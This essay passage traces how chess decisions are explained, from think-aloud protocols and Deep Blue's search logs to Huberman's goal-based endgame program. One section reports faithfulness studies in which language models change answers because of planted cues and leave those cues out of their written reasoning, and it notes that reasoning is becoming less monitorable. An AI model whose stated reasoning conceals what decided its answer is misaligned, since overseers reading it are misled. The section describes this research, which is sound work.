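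Newell and Simon divided the player's words into small statements and separated moves he considered from relationships he noticed. When he said that Black's queen was threatening a pawn, they recorded a threat. When he said that his bishop could take the knight and went on to Black's likely answer, they recorded a move. They then drew each position he considered as a circle and each move as a line leading to the next circle. The result was a tree of 64 positions, including the one on the board. He had mentioned all but four, which they inferred.

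Some passages were hard to code. At one point the player said he would take a knight with a knight, then immediately said he would take it with a bishop. The second statement could be a correction or the next move in the line. Newell and Simon chose the only reading that fitted everything else he said, but a less talkative player might have left several readings possible.

They also drew the tree in the order in which he had explored it. His first long line began with the bishop capture. He considered two ways for Black to recapture and followed one through another exchange to a queen move by White and a retreat by Black's queen. Then he went back to the position on the board and started again, making 23 starts in all from only eight different first moves. The drawing shows the progressive deepening that de Groot had described, since he either extended an old line or tried a new reply each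 time he returned.

Chess programs of the period usually searched differently, following one line to its end, then going back a single ply to try the next reply, until they had finished that part of the tree. They had to store which branches remained at every level. Newell and Simon suggest that the club player's method put less strain on his memory. He had to keep only one line in mind, and the board always showed where it began. If he lost track, he could start again and lose only that line.

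His opinion of the bishop capture changed several times. At first he thought it won a pawn, then that it won a piece for a pawn. After looking at other moves he came back to it, found a different way for Black to recapture and decided that it gained nothing. He looked for a direct attack on the king, ran into difficulties and returned once more to the capture, which he chose after more than 16 minutes.

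Newell and Simon wrote down six rules that would produce a similar sequence. One was to keep examining a first move while the results are good and to switch when they are bad. This rule applied on 21 occasions. The player followed it on 16 and broke it on two, and a different rule took priority on the other three. Newell and Simon had derived the rules from the same protocol, which weakens this evidence. They claim only that such a procedure could produce what the player did, and other procedures might do so too.

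The club player chose the same move as four of de Groot's five grandmasters, but Newell and Simon found that he had missed several essential features of the position. Someone who saw only his move would have grouped him with the grandmasters. The protocol shows a much less secure analysis, with gaps that anyone who knows the position can find.

### Whether people know their own reasons

A protocol can be accurate about the moves a player examined and still give false reasons for them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People may not notice what influenced a response, or may notice it without realising it had an effect.

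In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. People strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked for reasons, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that position could have mattered. Because the pairs were identical, the experimenters could tell that these answers were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation offer a plausible theory of what usually causes such a choice, much as an outside observer might.

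Herbert Simon, who had analysed the club player's protocol, replied with Ericsson three years later in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). They argue that the accuracy of a report depends on what was in the person's short-term memory, the small amount of information that someone is attending to at a given moment. People who think aloud can put that information into words as they use it. In their view, the inaccurate reports came from questions about information that people had never attended to, so they had nothing to remember and had to guess.

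By this account, the shoppers could not have answered, because they had no reason to attend to how the table's layout affected their judgement and the experimenters asked only after they had chosen. De Groot's players, by contrast, reported moves while they were still calculating them. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who reported during a decision produced more separate statements than people who reported afterwards, and gave more insight into the intermediate steps.

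The two positions conflict less over chess than they appear to. When a player says "if I take the knight, he takes back with the pawn", he is reporting a line he is attending to, and Ericsson and Simon give good reasons to believe him. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to his explanation of why he thought of taking the knight at all, since the idea may have come from thousands of earlier games without his noticing how. De Groot's results suggest that masters and experts differ most in how they come to think of a move.

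The theory gives less reason to trust de Groot's instructions. Ericsson and Simon hold that talking alters a person's thinking only when the person is told to report information they would otherwise have ignored. A player who would normally think "there" had to name the square for de Groot. De Groot found that this took even the strongest masters some extra effort, and could be harder still for less practised players. Weaker players may therefore have spent some of their time on position A describing moves.

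### Reasoning written by language models

Language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For a chess position, this reasoning can look much like a think-aloud protocol, with candidate moves, expected replies and a conclusion. But unlike a person's spoken words, which may or may not influence what they think next, a model's written reasoning is always among the inputs to its move, because each token it writes becomes part of the input from which it computes the next one.

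In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament between eight general-purpose language models. The models received positions as text and could not consult an engine. A model that failed to produce a legal move in four attempts lost the game. Kimi K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four games of its match against OpenAI's o3 this way. o3 won the tournament.

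The forfeit rule tested only the move a model submitted. A fuller check would also cover the model's reasoning. A program that implements the rules can replay every line the model wrote and find the first illegal move. An engine can evaluate the final position of each legal line and compare the result with the model's own evaluation. A reader can check whether the model played the move it chose in its reasoning.

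In position A, for example, a model might write that the bishop capture wins a piece because Black has to recapture with a knight. Every move in that line is legal, and White does win a piece. The argument still fails, because Black can recapture with a pawn. If the model then plays the bishop capture, its move is the best one and matches its reasoning, but its reasoning leaves out Black's best reply. The college player's protocol had similar gaps.

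Training a model to choose better moves doesn't necessarily improve its explanations. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models on chess problems and used a separate chess network to grade the moves they chose. The models improved, but levelled off far below expert strength. Because the grade depended on the move, a model could earn a good grade with a false line of analysis if it ended in a good move.

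### Planting a cue

Even a sound line of analysis may have had nothing to do with the choice. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In the usual test, which resembles the stockings experiment, they ask a model the same question twice, once with a cue that points to a particular answer and once without it. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, the cue has probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

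*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used position as a cue, as Nisbett and Wilson had. Models were given several worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. They became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their explanations, the models defended that answer with arguments about the question and almost never mentioned the pattern.

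Those models lacked the long training in written reasoning that later models received. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two of the later models. Their cues included an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. When a cue changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

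These results show that a fluent argument can leave out what decided the answer, so a reader can't assume that the reasons given are the only ones. The percentages cover only cases in which a planted cue changed the answer, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. The questions also came from general knowledge and science tests, where a model can adopt a suggested answer without much work. A long chess calculation might depend more on what the model writes down.

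The rates also come from early-2025 models and may not hold for later ones. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that people who read it are less able to tell what the model is doing or why. A model's reasoning can become less informative while its answers improve.

A chess version of the cue test would be simple to run. An experimenter could add a note to the position saying that a grandmaster recommends a certain poor move, then compare the model's choices with and without the note. Human players would remember the position, so she would need two groups, one shown the note and one not. She could estimate how often the note changed a choice, but could not tell whose choices it had changed.

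### Checking one report against another

Experimenters can also alter a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut some chains of reasoning short and inserted mistakes into others, then had the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the reasoning. They found that this dependence varied greatly between tasks.

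In a chess position, the experimenter could change Black's reply in a line the model has written so that the recommended move appears to lose a queen. A model that relies on the line should then reconsider. If it plays the same move, it may have chosen the move before writing the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and ignored it. To find out which, she would have to read what the model writes after the change and repeat the test with other mistakes. No experimenter can do this to a person. De Groot could interrupt a player, but he couldn't replace a thought with a false one and let the player carry on as if it were his own.

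A human player's report has to be checked against evidence from outside it. Long pauses can show that a player is working on something he hasn't mentioned, and eye movements can show which squares he is looking at. Newell and Simon thought that protocols probably undercount the positions players consider, because players leave some out, but they judged that the true number could not be more than double the estimate. They based that judgement on their reading of protocols, though, and the model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to players' moves planned further ahead than people said they did.

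The text of a model's reasoning has no gaps of that kind, since the company running the model can read every token, even if its customers see only a summary. But the text omits the calculation that produced each token. The model may begin its reasoning with the bishop capture because something in its activations already favoured that move, just as a grandmaster may begin with it because the position looks familiar. Neither the model's text nor the grandmaster's account explains where that first idea came from. A conventional search program can at least print the moves it generated and the values it gave them, without describing its reasons in words.

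## Records of a program's search, from McCarthy's proposal to Deep Blue

John McCarthy asked for printouts of this kind in a letter of 24 April 1979 to Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University. Newborn helped to organise the yearly tournament for chess programs held by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He had invited McCarthy to give out the awards, and McCarthy (1979) suggested a change in the rules in his reply.

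McCarthy was bothered that commentators annotated programs' games as if people had played them, especially when the sponsor was the ACM, which he thought should look for chances to advance computer science. He proposed that from 1980 the tournament admit only programs that could print at least minimal information about their search.

### The printout McCarthy wanted

McCarthy's model was an old program for Kalah, a game in which players sow counters around a board of small pits. The program ran on a PDP-1, an early 1960s computer, with 4,096 18-bit words of memory, or about nine kilobytes. McCarthy admitted that he had no recent experience with chess programs, but he thought any of them could do what the Kalah program had done in so little memory.

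After each move, the Kalah program printed the first two plies of the tree it had examined, then extended each line with the principal variation to the greatest depth it had reached. For each line, it gave the value of the final position and the effort spent on that part of the tree, measured in positions. McCarthy was willing to accept computer time as the measure instead, because he only wanted to compare parts of the tree.

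He suggested that programs also print alpha and beta, two numbers that limit the search of each variation, and store the settings they used for each move. A commentator could then have the program evaluate the move again, and could ask whether it had considered a particular line.

McCarthy thought a program would have time to print all this while its opponent was choosing a move. He expected the rule to raise the scientific level of the tournament. The public would learn that researchers did know something about how the programs worked and how they differed from human thought. He also expected programs to improve, because their critics would be better informed.

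In a puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight and then checkmates with a rook. If a program plays a different move, a commentator can't tell from that move alone whether the program never examined the sacrifice or examined it and misjudged it. If the program had stopped searching one ply before the checkmate, McCarthy's printout would show the knight move and the pawn capture, with no further moves and a value of about −3.

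A Kalah player usually has at most six moves, so the first two plies produce no more than 36 lines. With Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves per position, a chess program would print about 900 lines. Nobody could read them all during a game, but a commentator could go straight to the lines on which the program had spent the most effort.

### Alpha-beta search

McCarthy warned that the values and lines in his printout were "sometimes distorted by alpha-beta cutoffs". Alpha-beta search finds the same move as a full minimax search but skips branches that cannot affect the choice.

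Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program examines A first and finds that Black's replies lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to White. Black will choose the reply worth 3, so A is worth 3. The program then turns to B, where Black's first reply leads to a position worth 2. White can get at most 2 from B but can get 3 from A, so the program drops B without examining Black's other reply.

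The choice of A is correct, but the 2 that the program prints beside B is only an upper bound. The unexamined reply might be worth −9, so B might lose a queen even though the printout makes it look only slightly worse than A. The printed line is also misleading. It shows B followed by Black's first reply, which looks like a prediction of Black's move, but the search has established only that this reply is good enough to rule B out.

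The printout also depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had no other move to compare B with, so it would have examined both replies and printed −9. It would then have examined A, printed 3 and chosen A as before.

The alpha and beta values McCarthy asked for deal with this problem. Alpha is the value White can be sure of from the moves examined so far, and it is 3 when the search enters B. Beta is the value to which Black can already hold White by choosing differently earlier in the line. A result between alpha and beta is exact. A result at or below alpha is an upper bound, and one at or above beta is a lower bound. A commentator who sees that the program entered B with an alpha of 3 and came out with 2 knows that B is worth 2 or less.

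Such bounds are very common. If White has 30 moves and Black has 30 replies to each, a full search of two plies examines 900 positions. Suppose an alpha-beta program starts with White's best move, and the first reply it tries against each of the others is good enough to rule that move out. It examines all 30 replies to the best move and one reply to each of the other 29, for a total of 59 positions instead of 900. However, 29 of the 30 values it prints are only upper bounds. Programmers try hard to have the best moves examined first, so a better program may give less exact information about the moves it rejects.

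### Why commentators still lacked the lines

McCarthy's later writing suggests that the ACM either never adopted his rule or got little from it. In notes for a November lecture, McCarthy (1988) repeated the complaint and added that people could have had the computer go through its tree and report whether a certain position had come up and what value it had received. In his 1989 draft on making computer chess more scientific, he wrote that the lines the programs had analysed were still unknown.

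The draft attributes this to sport and commerce, neither of which mainly produces scientific papers. The tournament calendar also encouraged programmers to think one to three years ahead. Research agencies were little help because chess looked frivolous. McCarthy had once persuaded a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that a student's thesis on chess tactics had scientific value, but the manager asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support when he published it.

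Newborn remembered a more open community. He says in Spicer's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006) that good ideas spread quickly, that the ACM conferences held panel discussions nearly every year, and that the programmers usually went out to dinner together after the games. Both men may be right, because a programmer can explain a search method to rivals and still have no record of what the program examined on a particular move.

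Jonathan Schaeffer, a chess programmer at the University of Alberta, was closer to McCarthy's view. In his contribution to *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he argues that faster programs won more games, so programmers preferred a 10% gain in speed to longer research projects. He also complains that nobody understood how a program's search and its chess knowledge interact to produce errors. Records of the search could have helped researchers study those errors.

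In his draft, McCarthy proposed a contest to run alongside the usual tournaments. Judges would pick critical positions and ask questions about them, and contestants would bring their own favourite positions to see which program could find the answer while examining the fewest positions.

In June 1997, a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, McCarthy reviewed Newborn's book about their 1996 match. The review, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. It criticised Newborn's commentary for making almost no use of the lines the programs had examined or the time they had spent on them, the same complaint McCarthy had sent Newborn eighteen years earlier.

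In the review, McCarthy also writes that chess programs spend most of their time rejecting the same moves, millions of times each. An early Soviet program had avoided some of this repetition by treating a move as bad if a similar move had failed in a parallel position, unless something had changed to rescue it. Later programmers abandoned the method. The repetition cannot be seen in the moves of a game, but a count of the effort spent on each part of the tree would have made it obvious.

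### The disputed moves of 1997

Newborn had helped to arrange the matches between Kasparov and Deep Blue, and the ACM officiated at the second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine, which had 30 processors and 480 chess chips. One processor searched the top of the game tree, the others continued from where it stopped, and the chips searched the last few plies. In searches longer than a minute, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features.

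The audience followed the games on screens in an auditorium, with commentary by strong players. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that the commentators analysed the games with Fritz, a different program. In the first game, Fritz's evaluations reportedly differed greatly from Deep Blue's. The spectators could therefore see Fritz's analysis of each position, but not the analysis Deep Blue used to choose its moves.

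Kasparov won the first game. By move 36 of the second, Deep Blue, playing White, had him under pressure on the queen's side. The grandmasters watching expected it to move its queen to b6. The Independent's *Chess* column gave the line they had in mind, in which the queen captures a pawn but Black pushes one of his own to e4 and begins to free his pieces. Deep Blue exchanged pawns on b5 instead. On the next move it could again have moved the queen to b6, but it placed a bishop on e4, directly in front of Black's pawn. The column annotated the game in the style McCarthy had been complaining about, calling White's whole game a masterpiece of subtlety and crediting Deep Blue with working out from first principles a strategy that people need a lifetime to master.

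Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. People analysing the game on the internet soon found that he might have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that White's king could not escape. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the final position only "possibly drawn", but Kasparov accepted that he had missed a draw. After the third game he told the audience that he could not understand how a machine could find the bishop move, which he believed only the world's top players would see, and then overlook an easy draw. He suggested that people might have been choosing some of Deep Blue's moves.

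Schaeffer and Plaat had a simpler explanation. Deep Blue could search deep enough to find the advantages of the bishop move, but the perpetual check lay a few plies beyond that depth. A human player who can see one will often see the other, since both require judging where the danger is, but a few plies can determine whether a search program finds the perpetual check at all.

### Kasparov's request for the logs

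Kasparov demanded printouts of Deep Blue's analysis, and IBM refused while the match was in progress. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked with IBM's team, later justified the refusal by saying that nobody would expect a human opponent, in the middle of a match, to explain his strategy and reveal every variation he had considered. This is a fair point while games remain, because a log shows which positions a program overrates, and Kasparov could have steered towards them without revealing anything comparable about himself. The argument does not justify keeping the logs secret after the last game.

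*Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, an unsigned copy of a press report from the end of the match, says that IBM agreed on the Saturday to leave a copy of the logs with a neutral party. IBM then announced that it would not release them to Kasparov or the public. Accounts conflict on what happened next. Hoekenga writes that IBM gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017) says that IBM withheld the detailed logs until it had decommissioned the machine. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, says that they appeared on IBM's website roughly three years after that. Kasparov may have received some pages privately long before the public saw the full set, but none of the three accounts says so.

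The delay made the logs less useful as evidence against cheating. There is no sign that anyone altered them, but someone could have done so in three years. Giving a copy to a neutral party on the day of the game would have removed that doubt. Investigators could also have checked the logs by running Deep Blue on the same positions again, but this became impossible when IBM dismantled it.

Even an intact Deep Blue might not have played the same moves. Its designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, because many processors were searching at once. If one finishes slightly earlier, the others may receive a new alpha in time to drop a branch they would otherwise have searched. McCarthy's idea of storing a program's settings so that it could repeat a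 move works only if the settings determine the result. For Deep Blue, IBM would also have had to record the order in which the processors finished.

### The log of the bishop move

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, quoted the log for the bishop move in an online discussion years later. Like most engines, Deep Blue searched a position repeatedly, going deeper on each pass. The log that Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, reproduces has these scores for the two moves:

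| Pass | Queen to b6 | Bishop to e4 | Time at end of pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53 | – | 9 |
| 10 | 55 | – | 33 |
| 11 | 32 | 37 | 182 |
| 12 (unfinished) | – | 37 | 199 |

The scores appear to be in hundredths of a pawn and the times in seconds. Until the tenth pass, Deep Blue's first choice was the queen move that the grandmasters had expected on the previous turn, and it would have played that move if it had stopped after 33 seconds. On the eleventh pass, the queen move's score dropped and the bishop move overtook it by 0.05 of a pawn.

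Kasparov wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" in declining a short-term advantage. The log is hard to reconcile with that description, since the machine ranked the queen move first for ten passes and dropped it only when a deeper search lowered the move's score.

The real margin may have been larger than 0.05. Hyatt says that the queen move "failed low", meaning its score fell below the expected value. Such a score is often only an upper bound, like the 2 beside move B. Crafty marks these scores with a less-than sign. When Hyatt ran Crafty on the same position, its score for the queen move fell from 1.13 pawns to "less than 0.97", then settled at 0.51 after further searching. The bishop move then scored 0.70. Crafty took about half a minute on an old computer to make the same switch as Deep Blue.

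In an early account, Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that Deep Blue had spent roughly 15 minutes on the bishop move, far more than its usual three. If the log's times are in seconds, Deep Blue spent three minutes and 19 seconds on it.

Kasparov believed that the queen move won a pawn. Hyatt says that it doesn't, and that Kasparov had miscalculated. Schaeffer and Plaat say that the move did win material but gave Black good play in return. The log doesn't show which of these Deep Blue's search had found, because for the eleventh pass it prints only the line that begins with the bishop move, without the replies that lowered the queen move's score. In Crafty's analysis, Black answers the queen move by exchanging rooks and then offering to exchange queens. This is why Crafty prefers the bishop move, but Deep Blue's reason may have been different. The Kalah program, with its nine kilobytes, would have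 printed the rejected move with the replies it had examined.

The pawn exchange on move 36 has puzzled people for longer. Lar Mader noted that Deep Blue had spent almost seven minutes on it, enough by his estimate to examine about 55 billion positions. He gave the position to two engines from 2006 and let each examine at least as many. Fritz 9 examined 74 billion positions in 21 hours, and Deep Shredder 9 examined 65 billion in 47 hours. Both chose the queen move. Shredder ranked the pawn exchange second and Fritz ranked it fourth. Mader found this odd because he expected newer programs to make better use of the same amount of searching.

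Mader's experiment is weak evidence that a person intervened. Two programs that examine the same number of positions examine different ones and score them differently. Deep Blue followed forcing lines much further than other lines, and no other program shared its evaluation function. The scores Mader printed also fell as the engines searched deeper, from 2.00 to 1.04 pawns in Fritz and from 1.39 to 0.52 in Shredder. The queen move was losing its lead in their searches too, though neither had found a better move when Mader stopped them.

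### A random move in the first game

Deep Blue's 44th move in the first game caused a different misunderstanding. The machine was already losing when it moved a rook to d1, and it resigned after Kasparov's next move. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that it had been calculating a move that would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play a random move at the last second.

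Hsu had already described the bug in his 2002 book about the project, *Behind Deep Blue*. According to passages quoted in the same online discussion as the log, the machine was supposed to move the rook to f5. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. It was related to how the program managed its time. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it that night. Two of the designers gave the same account, so there is little reason to doubt that the bug existed.

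The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. The statistician Nate Silver made the story famous in *The Signal and the Noise*. In a retelling by the radio series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, Kasparov decided that such a strange move must come from extraordinarily deep calculation. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov therefore overestimated Deep Blue in the second game and assumed that it would never allow a draw, but Campbell says he doesn't know whether this is true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard asked him about it and reported that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. His denial is not conclusive, since Nisbett and Wilson found that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but there is no good evidence that the move did affect him.

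Hyatt's own part in the discussion makes the mistake attributed to Kasparov more believable. Hyatt had spent decades writing chess programs, but with only the rook move to go on, he found an intelligent reason for what was a programming error. Before he was shown the passages from Hsu's book, he had dismissed the idea of a random move. Another participant reminded him that he had even suggested the move might have been the best Deep Blue could see, which would have required an extremely deep search.

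A printout of the search would probably have prevented this. If the last line of analysis begins with a rook move to f5 and the machine then plays the rook to d1, a reader can see that something went wrong between the search and the move.

### What engines report now

Engines now provide much of what McCarthy asked for. While searching, a typical engine reports its depth, its score for the best move, the number of positions examined, the time taken and the principal variation. The protocol that most engines use to communicate with other software can also mark a score as an upper or lower bound. Leela can list the network's probability for every legal move and the number of times the search has visited that move. The visit count is a measure of effort like the one in the Kalah program. Spectators of the Top Chess Engine Championship can watch both engines' scores and expected lines during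 the game.

Users can usually ask for several of the best moves, with a line for each. This takes longer than finding the best move alone, because the engine has to compute proper scores for moves that alpha-beta search would have dropped. The reports seldom include more than this, so a commentator may learn that a move was third best without seeing which replies lowered its score. The principal variation can also be uninformative. In Mader's printout, Deep Shredder's line had only two moves, one by each side, until the search had passed a depth of 22 plies.

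McCarthy predicted in 1989 that spectators would use computers to help them understand why players had made their moves. They do, but they usually run an engine that isn't playing in the game, as the commentators did with Fritz in 1997. That engine may show that a move was a mistake without showing why the player or program made it. A spectator who has the same engine that played the game can run it on a particular line. But the engine then searches again, perhaps for longer or on a faster machine, and the result can't establish what the first search considered.

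### What a full record would leave unexplained

In 1996, three weeks after the first match, a public relations manager at IBM suggested that the Deep Blue team explain to Horgan why the machine had made certain moves. Campbell said this was hard because each move came from a search of about 20 billion moves. Hsu added that the team could see only one line. Chung-Jen Tan, the project manager, explained that the machine printed just the principal line because even recording so many positions was difficult.

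At the average speed of the 1997 machine, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. Someone who read one position every second without stopping would need more than 700 years to read them all. Most of the record would be unnecessary for explaining the choice, however, and the amount needed can be roughly estimated.

Take a search of 12 plies, about the depth to which Deep Blue examined every line in three minutes, and assume 30 legal moves in each position. White moves on six of the plies and Black on the other six. To show that White can get at least a certain value, the record needs only one good move for White at each turn, but it has to include every reply by Black. That makes 30^6 lines, or 729 million. To show that White can't get more, it needs every move by White and one good reply by Black each time, which is another 729 million. The two sets have exactly one line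 in common, the principal variation, so the total is:

30^6 + 30^6 − 1 ≈ 1.46 billion lines

This is the smallest record that justifies the value of the chosen move. A real program examines more because it doesn't always try the best moves first. Deep Blue didn't print the lines that showed why it rejected other moves.

Many values in a full record would also be less informative than they look. Campbell and colleagues explain that the chess chips used a simplified alpha-beta search with no gap between alpha and beta, so each search could establish only whether a position was better or worse than a given score. The machine had to search again when it needed an exact score. The chips also skipped the slower part of the evaluation when a quick estimate was good enough.

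An exact score doesn't explain why a position at the end of a line should be worth 37 and not 20. The record could list the features that the chip had found, such as a pinned piece or an exposed king, with the weight of each, but the weights themselves are harder to explain. The team spent most of the time between the two matches designing and tuning the evaluation function, partly in response to problems in the 1996 games. Hsu had told the 1991 panel that when chess experts adjusted the evaluation function of Deep Thought, the earlier machine, it improved little and sometimes played worse. The best available reason for choosing a weight may be that the machine won more games with it.

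Hoekenga reports that Kasparov remained unhappy after he received his printouts, because they showed which lines the computer had considered but not why it had chosen one. For the bishop move, the log partly explains the choice, since it shows when the queen move lost its lead. Kasparov presumably wanted the kind of reason players give each other, for example that the bishop stops Black's pawn from advancing and so keeps Black's pieces shut in. That may be a good account of what the move achieves, but the program chose it by comparing scores, which didn't require stating such a purpose.

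With the full record, an investigator could test this explanation by picking out the lines in which Black's pawn advances after the queen move and checking whether those are the lines that lowered the move's score. If so, the players' explanation would fit the calculation as well as the position. The investigator would still have needed a chess player to supply the idea. Barbara Huberman and Donald Michie, whose work McCarthy thought Newborn's book should have covered, had started from ideas that a player could state and built programs around them.

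## Programs written so that people can follow them

Barbara Huberman, later Barbara Liskov, was McCarthy's doctoral student at Stanford. In *A Program to Play Chess End Games*, Huberman (1968) asked whether the instructions in a chess book contain enough information for a computer to play by. She chose three endgames in which White has to checkmate a lone king with a rook, with two bishops, or with a bishop and a knight. A beginner can learn the rook endgame from about a page of text, but the bishop and knight endgame is hard even for experienced players.

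Chess books teach the reader what to aim for next, such as driving Black's king to the edge of the board, and treat any position that achieves this as progress. They seldom score positions with numbers. Huberman built her program on the same idea. Instead of an evaluation function, it has two tests, *better* and *worse*, each of which compares a possible future position with the present one. The program searches for a way to reach a better position whatever Black does, plays the moves it has found, and repeats the process from the new position until checkmate.

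### Progress in the rook endgame

A rook controls the rank and file it stands on, so a rook on d4 can shut Black's king into the twelve squares from e1 to h3. Huberman took the idea of shrinking this area from a book by the grandmaster Reuben Fine. She sorted every position in the endgame into five stages:

| Stage | Positions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stalemate, or Black can take the rook |
| 1 | Any position that fits no other stage |
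| 2 | The rook confines Black's king to more than two squares, and White's king is near enough to protect the rook |
| 3 | The same, with exactly two squares |
| 4 | Checkmate |

Let *p* be the present position, *q* a later one, *st* the stage and *m* the number of squares left to Black's king. The basic test is:

better(*p*, *q*) if st(*q*) > st(*p*), or if st(*q*) = st(*p*) and m(*q*) < m(*p*)

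The number *m* matters only in stage 2. In that stage, Huberman also counted bringing White's king closer to the rook as progress. A position is worse if it is in stage 0, or if it is in the same stage and Black's king has a larger area.

Suppose White has a king on e5 and a rook on d4, Black's king is on e2, and White is to move. The rook confines Black's king to an area of twelve squares. Moving the rook to d3 would reduce the area to eight, but Black would take the rook. No other single move makes progress, so the program has to look further ahead. White's king is next to the rook, and Huberman's rules discard any king move that would take it away from the rook, as well as any rook move that would enlarge the area or lose the rook. This leaves two moves, king to d5 and king to e4.

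After king to d5, Black can attack the rook by moving to e3, and White then has no move that leaves Black fewer than twelve squares. After king to e4, Black's king can go only to e1, f1 or f2. White can answer each of these by moving the rook to d3, where the king protects it, which leaves Black eight squares. Every branch ends in a better position, so the program accepts king to e4 and stores its answers to the three replies. Huberman calls such a structure a forcing tree.

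After king to e4, the position is in stage 1, because White's king has stepped onto the edge of the area and interrupted the rook's control. The move by itself is a step backwards, but the program can still choose it because *worse* does not rule out every drop to a lower stage and *better* applies to the ends of the branches. A teacher might say that the king has to push Black back before the rook can advance. The tree supports almost the same explanation, since the area shrinks from twelve squares at the root to eight at the end of every branch. Deep Blue's log contained no comparable reason for its bishop move.

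The program played these moves in one of the games Huberman printed, and gave checkmate on its seventeenth move. Fine's analysis reaches checkmate in sixteen moves from the same starting point. The program wasted a move at the beginning because it stops at the first better position it finds instead of looking for the best one.

Huberman also argued that the program would always reach checkmate. Black can never force White back to a lower stage or a larger area, and the number of stages and area sizes is finite, so the improvements have to end. The argument is informal, and she worked through only some of the cases in detail. Still, most programmers could not argue even this much for an evaluation function. A program that uses one may rate a winning position highly for fifty moves without ever winning.

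The books were less complete than they look. Huberman could usually take the rough stages from the text, but she had difficulty defining them exactly, and more difficulty finding the extra pruning rules that kept the search short. She got those rules by studying which paths the program should and shouldn't follow. In the rook endgame, the rules compare several distances between the pieces in ways that neither Fine nor Capablanca, her other source, mentions. A chess player would recognise the program's main idea at once but might have trouble following its pruning rules.

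### The human window

In 1977, by contrast, Ken Thompson's table for king and queen against king and rook gave perfect play without any stated aims. It held about four million positions, excluding mirror images. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes at length an account by the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie of the table's demonstration at a conference in Toronto. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen against the table's defence and failed repeatedly. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor Thompson could explain them.

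Printed at 400 positions to a page, such a table would fill 10,000 pages. Anyone patient enough could play from it by looking up each position and making the move beside it, but they would not know why the move was good and might well think it a mistake.

A program that contains only the rules of chess and the minimax procedure has the reverse problem. It is short enough for a person to read and check, but nobody could carry it out by hand, because most positions in the endgame are many moves from the end. Michie's human window is the range of designs between the table, which relies on memory, and the full search, which relies on calculation. A person can both understand and carry out the designs in this range.

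| Design | What it stores | What it calculates | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | Every position with its best move | One look-up | No | Yes |
| Rules of chess alone | Almost nothing | The whole game tree | Yes | No |
| Types of position, each with a move | A set of tests | The tests | Yes, if the tests use familiar ideas | Yes |
| Types of position, each with a goal | Tests and goals | A short search for each goal | Yes | Yes |

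Huberman's program is close to the last design. Goals save a lot of calculation because a game tree grows exponentially with depth. If each side has ten moves at every turn, a 12-ply search covers 10^12 lines. Three successive four-ply searches, one for each goal, cover only 3 × 10^4 lines, provided that each goal leads towards the win.

Michie's interest in understandable programs went beyond chess. He cited the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, which had put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing. At first they intervened when it was working well, and after they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when something did go wrong. Michie saw chess endgames as an inexpensive way to learn how to build programs that people could supervise.

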